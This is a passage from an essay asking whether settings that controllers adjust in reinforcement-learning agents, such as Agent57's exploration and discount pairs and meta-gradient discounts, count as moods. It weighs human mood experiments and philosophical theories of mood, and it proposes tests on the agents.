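In both the meta-gradient and Agent57 experiments, each Atari game had its own agent, so nothing that happened in *Pong* could affect play in *Skiing*. The good results on 57 games therefore provide no evidence about carry-over, which Nettle and Bateson consider necessary for mood.

When an opponent exploits one of the mood-labelled agents, the agent's mood falls, and this can change how it treats the next opponent, who may be willing to cooperate. This is a small example of a misleading mood, although both encounters are rounds of the same game. The momentum learner's mood also misleads it about trees that have not changed.

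### What still works when learning stops

Engineers often freeze a trained agent's weights before putting it to use. This matters for the comparison with moods because some settings affect what an agent does now, while others affect only how it learns. A learning rate and the coefficient of an entropy bonus make no difference once learning stops, and neither does the danger penalty in Fumarola and Ruan's first agent. A controller may have adjusted the entropy coefficient throughout a language model's training, but the coefficient no longer affects the finished model's answers. The temperature used to pick each word still matters, as does a game-playing agent's rate of random actions.

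Even if a setting can change a frozen agent's behaviour, the controller may no longer be able to change the setting. The five systems differ in this respect:

- In the meta-gradient agent, both networks receive γ as an input, so an engineer who changed γ by hand could alter the frozen agent's choices at once. But the controller works by calculating how γ affected a learning update. With no more updates, nothing in the agent moves γ.
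- In Agent57, the network receives the current pair as an input, and the bandit needs only the scores. The evaluator already alternates between five episodes of training its bandit and five episodes with the pair that has the best average. With frozen weights, it could go on switching pairs in response to its scores.
- The Schweighofer and Doya learner can keep adjusting its exploration, because this requires only running averages of reward.
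- The mood-labelled agents would still change how often they reconsider a move. The effect of mood on how many past payoffs they average would stop mattering, because it works through learning.
- The momentum learner would have moods without effects. If its expectations were stuck at 10 pieces of fruit and every tree gave 14, its mood would rise to 4 and stay there. But mood in this model changes only how good rewards seem when the animal learns from them, so its choices would stay the same.

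The last result shows a gap in the momentum equations as an account of human mood. Eldar and colleagues report that good moods increase risk-taking in laboratory experiments and in financial markets, possibly by making good outcomes seem more likely. This effect could change a decision immediately, even if the person learns nothing afterwards. To capture it, the model would need a second link, from mood to choice.

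The distinction is especially important under Nettle and Bateson's definition, which describes mood as changing an animal's thresholds for responding. By that standard, a learning rate is not a mood even during training, although a mood might control it. Agent57's pair of settings comes closer to meeting this definition than a learning rate does, although it fails the criteria of fortune and valence.

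An agent with frozen weights may also have a mood-like state that nobody designed as a setting. Agent57's network has a recurrent memory and receives the previous reward at each step, so a run of bad rewards could change how it plays for a while. But this memory resets to zero at the start of every episode, so it can't carry the effects of a bad game into the next one.

### Do people's moods change these settings?

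The comparison so far rests on the assumption that human moods do the sort of thing controllers do. In *What is in the feedback?*, Bakic, De Raedt and colleagues (2015) tested this directly by changing people's moods and measuring their learning rates and exploration.

The experimenters recruited 52 students and analysed the results of 45, with 14 in a happy group, 14 in a neutral group and 17 in a sad group. Participants vividly imagined reliving a happy, neutral or sad memory, and repeated this throughout the session. To strengthen the effect, they also saw false scores that placed them above, level with or slightly below their peers. The moods changed as intended, and by the last rating in the main experiment, average happiness on a 100-point scale was 68 in the happy group, 48 in the neutral group and 18 in the sad group.

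On each trial of the learning task, participants saw one of six pictures and had 0.8 seconds to press one of two keys. For two of the pictures, one key was always right. For another two, one key was right 80% of the time, and for the last two, the right key was random. After 240 trials with feedback, participants did another 120 without feedback, so they could only use what they had already learned. They then repeated the whole task with new pictures.

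Bakic and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the choices participants made with feedback. The happy, sad and neutral groups did not differ significantly in their learning rates or in the randomness of their choices, an indirect measure of exploration. Their accuracy was also similar, with and without feedback. The sad group gave correct answers faster, in 383 milliseconds on average, compared with 424 for the happy group and 427 for the neutral group. So mood may have affected the task, but not through learning rate or exploration.

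This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. With 14 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. The task also left little room for mood to affect learning or exploration. The correct keys stayed the same within each block, so participants had no reason to learn faster in response to a change, and with only two keys they had little to explore. Bakic and colleagues suggest testing mood in tasks with more options and changing odds.

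They also suspect that arousal matters. In their 2014 study, which used the same learning task, happy participants had a higher learning rate than neutral ones but did not explore more. The happy participants were also more aroused than the neutral ones, whereas in the 2015 experiment the difference in arousal was not significant. A happy mood may therefore speed up learning only when people are also aroused.

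*Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* reports evidence in the opposite direction. In one of its experiments, with about 55 people, recent events influenced responses more in a sad condition (0.13) than in a happy condition (0.03). The experiment measured implicit learning, which happens without awareness. The two groups were equally alert, so arousal is an unlikely explanation. The moods were mild, though, and even the sad group rated itself slightly more happy than sad.

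Results for natural changes in mood are also mixed. In an exploratory analysis, *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found that people learned less from losses in a bandit task on days when they were happier, and more when they were stressed. In a second task, where the better option sometimes switched, the same people's mood had no detectable relationship with learning. This counts somewhat against the idea that mood matters only when the odds change.

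The evidence that mood changes how good rewards seem is more consistent. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* used a wheel of fortune to change people's moods and compared several models of their choices. In the best-fitting model, good and bad moods altered the subjective value of rewards. This agrees with the slot-machine experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe and with their interpretation of depression.

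None of these experiments shows that mood changes exploration, and the links they report between mood and the learning rate go in different directions. If this pattern holds in larger studies, a controller that adjusts exploration and learning rates would not be doing what human moods do, even if it worked slowly and broadly. A better experiment would change mood and arousal separately, use four options whose odds drift, and have at least 64 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. It would also measure patience, because these experiments did not test whether mood changes how far ahead people look.

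### Experiments on the agents

Three experiments could settle much of what is uncertain about the agents.

The first test is to control the setting directly. If a setting plays the role of a mood, holding it constant while the agent's fortunes change should prevent the usual general change in behaviour, and changing it by hand while fortunes stay the same should produce that change. Engineers could run the first half of this test on MEME by comparing the normal agent with 16 versions, each restricted to one of its 16 pairs. MEME learns fast enough to make this practical, since 16 full runs on one game would take about 6.2 billion frames, less than a tenth of what Agent57 needed for *Skiing*. If the best constant pair did as well as the bandit, changing the settings during training would not have improved performance.

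The second experiment is to raise all rewards equally. The simplest way is to pay a bonus on the first step of every episode, whatever the agent does, so that the bonus can't favour longer episodes or particular actions. The systems should respond differently:

- The Schweighofer and Doya learner should become more decisive for a while and then return to normal.
- The momentum learner should be in a good mood until it comes to expect the bonus.
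- The mood-labelled agents, whose payoffs come in single rounds, would get the bonus in each round. Their moods should rise and stay higher, because average payoff is part of the mood formula.
- Agent57's actors should switch pairs in no consistent direction until their windows refill.
- The meta-gradient agent's γ should hardly react once the agent has learned the new value of the starting position, because γ never multiplies the first reward.

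An equivalent penalty should reverse the effect in any system that tracks whether outcomes are good or bad. In humans, the evidence suggests a temporary shift in a consistent direction, so the first two systems should come closest to the human pattern.

The third experiment switches the agent to an unrelated task mid-run. An engineer would train an agent to play two games well, then give one copy a run of undeserved losses in the first game and another copy a lucky run, before switching both to the second game. If the controller acts like a mood, the two copies should at first play the second game differently, and the difference should fade as they discover that this game hasn't changed.

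Ordinary learning could also cause a difference, since the losses would alter weights that the agent uses in both games. To exclude this, the engineer could make two identical copies of the agent with frozen weights, then give one the γ reached after bad luck and the other the γ reached after good luck. Any consistent difference in their play would then come from γ.

Agent57 would need an extra precaution, such as measuring each score against the usual score for that game. Otherwise, if scores run into the thousands in the first game and the tens in the second, a pair that the bandit has not yet tried in the second game would look far better than one that it has. The agent would then keep switching pairs for a reason unrelated to luck.

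The engineer could also vary how the two games are related. A setting that carries over should help the agent adapt if bad luck in the first game usually means scarce rewards in the second, but it should lower the agent's score at first if the games are independent.

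## Is a shared computational description enough to make a setting a mood?

The best argument for answering yes draws on the philosophy of mind. *Towards a computational theory of mood* (Sizer, 2000) identifies moods with processes in the mind's basic machinery, and a learning rate has a similar place in an artificial agent. If this theory is right, an agent might have a mood even if it fails most of the six tests above.

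### Moods as biases in the machinery of thought

Philosophers had usually explained affective states in terms of representations, mental states that are about something. Fear of a dog would involve a judgement that the dog is dangerous. Gloom is harder to explain this way because it doesn't seem to be about anything in particular.

In her dissertation, *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000), Sizer argues that a mood is a bias in the mind's functional architecture. This is her term for the operations underneath representations such as beliefs and desires. These operations, which include memory, attention and categorization, handle representations whatever they are about. On this view, a mood can affect a person's thoughts on any subject without having a subject of its own.

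The theory fits experiments summarised in *I Don't Feel like That!* (Cassaghi, 2022), which found that people in good moods take in a wider range of information and make more unusual associations, while some bad moods favour attention to detail. *Can Non Intentional Moods Be Rational* (Kos, 2024) illustrates the theory with Arthur, a student deciding whether to go to a mathematics lecture on a rainy morning. In a bad mood, he remembers getting soaked and sitting through useless lectures, while in a good mood he remembers productive ones and thinks about the semester as a whole. He wants to understand the theorem either way, but his mood changes which memories come to mind and how much he considers.

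Sizer concludes that moods are "cognitively impenetrable", a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Roughly, this means that beliefs and goals cannot change a mood in a way that makes sense given their content. Gloom can survive the knowledge that all is well, just as two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. But moods often respond to news. Kos describes a student who is dejected after a physics exam, finds that the top student gave the same answers, and cheers up. Cassaghi responds to a similar case by arguing that the new belief may trigger the change without being a reason for it.

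The next step is functionalism, the view that a state's functional role makes it the kind of mental state it is. A clock can run on a spring or a battery, and on this view a mood could likewise run on chemistry or silicon. Cassaghi points out that a functional description of a mood lists only what typically causes it and what it typically causes. It doesn't require the mood to be about anything or to feel like anything. The full argument then looks like this:

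1. A mood is a bias in general-purpose mental operations, and it represents nothing.
2. Anything that plays the same role is also a mood, whatever it is made of.
3. A setting adjusted by a controller is a bias in an agent's general-purpose operations, and it represents nothing.
4. The setting is therefore a mood.

Agent57's bandit even has a kind of cognitive impenetrability. It receives only scores, so the agent's knowledge that the next room is deadly can't change the bandit's choice until it affects a score.

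### Does changing the discount change the goal?

The learning rate fits the third premise well, since changing it leaves the agent's goal the same. The discount factor, γ, fits less well.

In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps, an agent should take the 1 at γ = 0.9 and wait for the 2 at γ = 0.99.

Two agents with the same γ but different learning rates will eventually agree about this choice, because the rewards never change and both can learn the correct values. If instead one agent has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ = 0.99, they will go on disagreeing even when they know all the same facts, which looks like a difference in preferences. Arthur's good mood gets him to the lecture by bringing useful memories to mind, not by making the later benefit count for more, as a higher γ would.

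There is some evidence that low mood doesn't change people's goals. Turner (2025), in *What's Low Mood All About?*, cites a 2011 study by Dickson, Moberly and Kinderman, which concluded that depressed people are no less motivated by their personal goals but are more pessimistic about reaching them.

One reply is that both main controllers use a fixed outer standard. The meta-gradient uses the reference discount, and Agent57's bandit uses the undiscounted score. If the reference discount is 0.99, an agent that takes the smaller, earlier reward because its own γ is 0.9 has made a mistake by that standard. Its short horizon is only a means to meeting the outer standard, much as a student who wants a degree might work better by planning one week at a time.

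This is a good reply if "the agent" includes the controller. But the part that picks actions has no access to the outer standard, and its value function and policy are both built around the current γ. A preference can serve a further standard and still be a preference. For example, natural selection shaped hunger as a means to survival and reproduction, but hunger is still a desire for food. It matters somewhat that the controller keeps revising γ while the agent learns, but the meta-gradient controller stops revising it once an engineer freezes the agent's weights. From then on, the agent pursues the return that its last γ defines.

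The same problem is more obvious in Agent57's novelty weight. In the coin room, the novelty-seeking policy avoids the coin. This may improve the whole system's later scores, but during that episode the policy is pursuing something other than the score.

### Thermostats, timetables and optimisers

Sizer's theory also seems to count too many things as moods. A heating controller might add up, hour by hour, how far the house is below 20 °C. After five hours at 17 °C, the total is 15 degree-hours, which makes the controller run the boiler harder. When the house gets back to 20 °C, the total is still 15, and it falls only if the house gets warmer than that. The total changes slowly, reflects past trouble, outlasts its cause and affects every room.

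Sizer can exclude the heating controller because it has no memory, attention or reasoning to bias in the relevant sense. A learning rate that falls on a fixed schedule is harder to exclude. Her theory identifies moods by what they bias, and McGuire explains in *Mood as More Than a Monitor of Energy* that the philosopher Muk Yan Wong had to add an account of what causes them. Without that account, the scheduled learning rate could count as a mood even though nothing that happens to the agent affects it.

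Wong proposes that a mood monitors a person's mental and physical energy and compares it with what the environment demands. Kos gives the example of Marcel, who lacks the energy to do all the preparation he needs before a chess match. His mood drops, and he focuses on the most important tasks and reasons more cautiously. This account would exclude timetables, but also most of the controllers, because they don't monitor energy. The learner in Njaradi and colleagues' model comes closest, because it balances effort against the progress it expects.

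Kos discusses an objection to Wong's account from the philosopher Anthony Hatzimoysis, who imagines a world with nothing worth pursuing. People in such a world would face no demands, so on Wong's account they should have energy to spare and be in an excellent mood. But finding nothing worthwhile is typical of depression. Kos replies that coping with such a world would take a lot of energy. McGuire's objection is that one quantity can't explain why some events make people anxious and others make them irritable or contented. The same objection applies to any controller that only raises or lowers one number.

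The optimiser Adam would still qualify if the state also had to respond to experience, because Adam responds to recent gradients and biases learning throughout the network. A spam filter trained with Adam would then have moods, and an agent with both Adam and a bandit might have two moods at once.

A defender could accept this, but "mood" would then convey very little about a system. They could instead require that the state also track good and bad fortune and affect choices. That would exclude the spam filter, but also Agent57's settings, which don't track fortune.

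### Two formulas for "control"

McGuire suggests explaining different moods through appraisals, such as how much control a person has over a situation. But designers would first have to decide what control is in a learning agent. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, compares two formulas and considers them equally plausible:

- The value of the current situation minus the value of the next one, which is meant to show how complete the agent's model of the world is.
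- The value of the best possible next situation minus the value of the worst, which represents the agent's freedom of choice.

Suppose an agent's current situation is worth 5 and it is about to move to one worth 8. The first formula gives −3, whatever the alternatives. The second gives 6 if the worst alternative is worth 2, but 0 if every alternative is also worth 8. The formulas therefore measure different things, and the mathematics does not show which one should have the name.

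Broekens lists four challenges for research on emotion in learning agents. The first is to justify calling a signal an emotion, a mood or an appraisal. The second is to create standard tests, because researchers keep inventing similar tasks without replicating each other's results, and small differences between tasks can matter a lot. The third is to explain how each kind of state should influence the choice of action, and the fourth is to work out what benefits to expect and in which tasks. For example, fear makes an animal flee or freeze at once. A version of fear that only adjusts the randomness of an agent's choices might raise its average reward without producing that immediate response.

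Under the third challenge, Broekens asks why mood should change the parameters of choice rather than the values of actions. He cites his own 2007 agent, in which affect set the inverse temperature, as an example of changing the parameters. The two approaches can be hard to distinguish if an observer sees only the agent's choices. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a softmax agent at a temperature of 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. Either doubling both values or halving the temperature raises this to 88%. Adding the same amount to both values doesn't change the percentage, so an observer couldn't detect a mood that made every action seem better by the same amount.

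Learning could separate the two cases, because doubled values would also enter the agent's prediction errors and a lower temperature would not. Broekens wants this sort of evidence. He proposes that psychologists and machine-learning researchers agree on a task, predict which emotional phenomenon should appear in it, and vary something known to affect that phenomenon in people. If a signal passes this test, he thinks sceptics should investigate why before rejecting the label. For mood, he suggests biasing an agent's prediction errors upwards or downwards to see whether the upward bias leads to more exploration.

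It may be possible to determine whether a setting counts as a mood, but a formula alone isn't enough, and most of the controllers were never tested for this.

### Irritability without anger

Moods also affect other states that most of these agents don't have. Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*, describes Annie, who comes home from work irritable. When her colleague Bill phones about a problem at work, she gets angry, snaps at him and slams down the phone. Price argues that Annie's irritability makes her quicker to get angry but doesn't itself motivate her to do anything in particular. Her anger motivates her to attack or intimidate Bill.

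Cassaghi makes the tendency to cause emotions part of what a mood is, so elation wouldn't be elation if it didn't tend to cause happiness. Wong describes a loop in which a mood biases how emotions appraise the environment, and the effects of those emotions on the body feed back into the mood (Hang Seng University of Hong Kong, *Dr. WONG Muk Yan*). Agent57's bandit isn't part of such a loop, because the designers gave the agent nothing that plays the role of anger, which a setting could otherwise make more likely.

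A defender could look for simple counterparts of emotions in the agent. Broekens notes that the value of a state resembles hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative, since hope involves anticipating a gain and fear involves anticipating a loss. A longer horizon would give distant losses more weight in the agent's value estimates, and so make it more "afraid" of them. Broekens similarly expects emotions such as hope to be stronger in long-term thinkers.

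This gives the discount some influence over emotion-like states, but it strengthens hope for distant gains just as much as fear of distant losses, whereas Price's apprehensive mood makes fear in particular more likely. The reply also depends on calling a value estimate "fear", a kind of label that Broekens says needs testing.

### Whether a mood has to be about something

Price also rejects the premise that moods represent nothing. In her account, irritability and apprehension are states of vigilance. The state behind Annie's irritable mood represents, roughly, that people are more likely than usual to treat her offensively in the near future. This content is general, but it can still be true or false. It may be true if Annie is irritable because her difficult father is about to ring, but it may well be false if she has just had too much coffee.

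Cassaghi argues for the opposite view from how we ordinarily explain behavior. "Benny ran away because she was anxious" makes sense as it stands, whereas "Benny ran away because she believed" is incomplete unless we say what she believed. Cassaghi adds that if anxiety represented Benny's whole environment as dangerous, she would have no reason to leave the room, since outside would be just as dangerous.

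The second argument works against theories on which moods are about the whole world, but less well against Price's view that they are about the chance of a certain kind of event. Price also denies that the way we explain behaviour shows that moods lack content. If Annie agrees to give Bill a pay rise because she has just seen a large spider coming towards her, her perception is about the spider even though the spider is not her reason for agreeing.

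Like Sizer, Turner starts from the functional role of moods, but challenges her by arguing that this role is evidence that moods have content. A low mood affects what people judge and what they decide to do, and Turner thinks the best explanation is that it represents both that good events are on average less likely than bad ones and that the person should limit the resources they use. *The puzzle of mood rationality* takes a position in between, that moods are representations in the cognitive scientist's sense but don't seem to the person to be about anything.

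If moods do have content, a setting might too. Under Price's definition, a state represents a condition if the mechanism behind it has the function of producing a response to that condition, and if the state has at least sometimes carried the information that the condition holds. Even the signal that triggers a blink has content by this standard. In the Schweighofer and Doya learner, a low inverse temperature indicates that rewards have recently fallen. If a designer can give a mechanism a function, as evolution can, the setting may well represent that fall in rewards.

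But that isn't the content Turner gives to low mood, and the learner responds by exploring rather than saving its resources. Agent57's choice of a long-horizon pair gives even less information about good and bad events, since it shows only that this pair has been scoring better than the others. The case for the controllers is therefore harder to make on Price's or Turner's theory than on Sizer's.

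A simpler objection is that moods have to be felt. Cassaghi denies this and argues that the feelings belong to the emotions that moods cause. On this view, an anxious person has many small episodes of fear, notices the bodily changes without attending to what each fear is about, and mistakes that experience for the feeling of the mood. Cassaghi acknowledges that this view is unpopular. If it is right, a lack of feeling wouldn't rule out a mood in an agent, but a lack of emotions still would. If moods do have to be felt, describing the controllers' functional role can't settle whether they have moods.

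### How finely to describe the role

Functionalists have to decide how much detail belongs in a functional role. The table gives three descriptions of mood and what fits each one.

| Description of the role | What fits |
|---|---|
| A slow state, shaped by the past, that affects the whole system | People, animals, the meta-gradient agent's discount, Adam, the heating controller |
| The same, but it also follows good and bad fortune, shifts responses to reward and threat, makes some emotions more likely and spills over into unrelated matters | People and probably many other animals |
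| The same, but it also disturbs sleep, alters facial expressions and changes reaction times by a few hundredths of a second | Humans, and perhaps not all of them |

People can defend either answer by choosing the description that suits them, the first if they want the controllers to have moods and the third if they don't. We therefore need a reason for choosing a level of detail that doesn't depend on the answer we want.

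One good reason is how people use the word "mood". We mention Annie's mood because Bill's call doesn't explain why she slammed down the phone. People also cite moods as mitigating circumstances, which makes sense only if a mood can cause reactions that the situation doesn't justify. We also use moods to predict how someone will react. If Annie is irritable, the next caller should be careful too, even if the call has nothing to do with work.

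These uses require more than the first description provides. A mood has to carry over to unrelated matters, make particular reactions more likely and have a direction, since we would expect something different from Annie if she were in a good mood. But it doesn't have to involve human reaction times or facial expressions. The third description would also make much of the research on animal moods meaningless, including Nettle and Bateson's theory. The second description is therefore the most reasonable, although its exact boundaries are debatable.

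By the same standard, calling an agent's setting a mood should add information. If we already know which pair of settings an Agent57 actor is using, hearing that it is in a bad mood adds nothing, because no pair is bad in the relevant sense. But if we hear that the animal in the orchard is in a good mood, we can predict that it will overrate the next tree, even if we know nothing about that tree. The word is informative in this case, though the momentum equations still cover only part of the second description because they leave out threats and emotions.

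An engineer could fairly reply that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, and that the first description is useful for comparing control systems. But using "mood" this way doesn't justify assuming that the system has anything else that goes with moods, such as valence or a tendency towards certain emotions.

### A model of one component

A more modest position is that a controller can be a useful model of one component of mood without being a mood. A pump can help explain how the heart moves blood even if it has no muscle and doesn't speed up when the body needs more oxygen. Similarly, the difference between Schweighofer and Doya's two reward averages could model how moods register a change in fortune. Agent57's paired exploration and discount settings could model how a single state changes several aspects of behaviour together, and the momentum learner could model how mood affects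 the value of rewards.

This position avoids most of the objections. It doesn't matter that a heating controller has a similar accumulated total, since two things can share a mechanism without both being moods. The model also doesn't need to contain anger or fear, as long as nobody claims it is complete.

Holders of this view still need evidence that the component exists in people, and so far the experiments that changed people's moods have not shown a change in exploration. They also need to show that their mechanism is better than others that would produce the same behaviour, which is difficult because doubling every value has the same effect on choices as halving the temperature. Finally, they need to say how the components fit together. A controller that explores more after a fall in reward can't simply be combined with Turner's low mood, which leads a person to do less.

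The hardest case for functionalists would be an agent that successfully combined the components. It would have a state that tracked how well it was doing, changed how it valued rewards and threats, made something like fear or anger more likely, and carried over from one task to the next. A functionalist who accepts the second description would have to say that this agent had a mood. Anyone who still called the state only a model of a mood would need to name what was missing, and if they answered "feeling", they would have given up the idea that a state's role is what makes it a mood.
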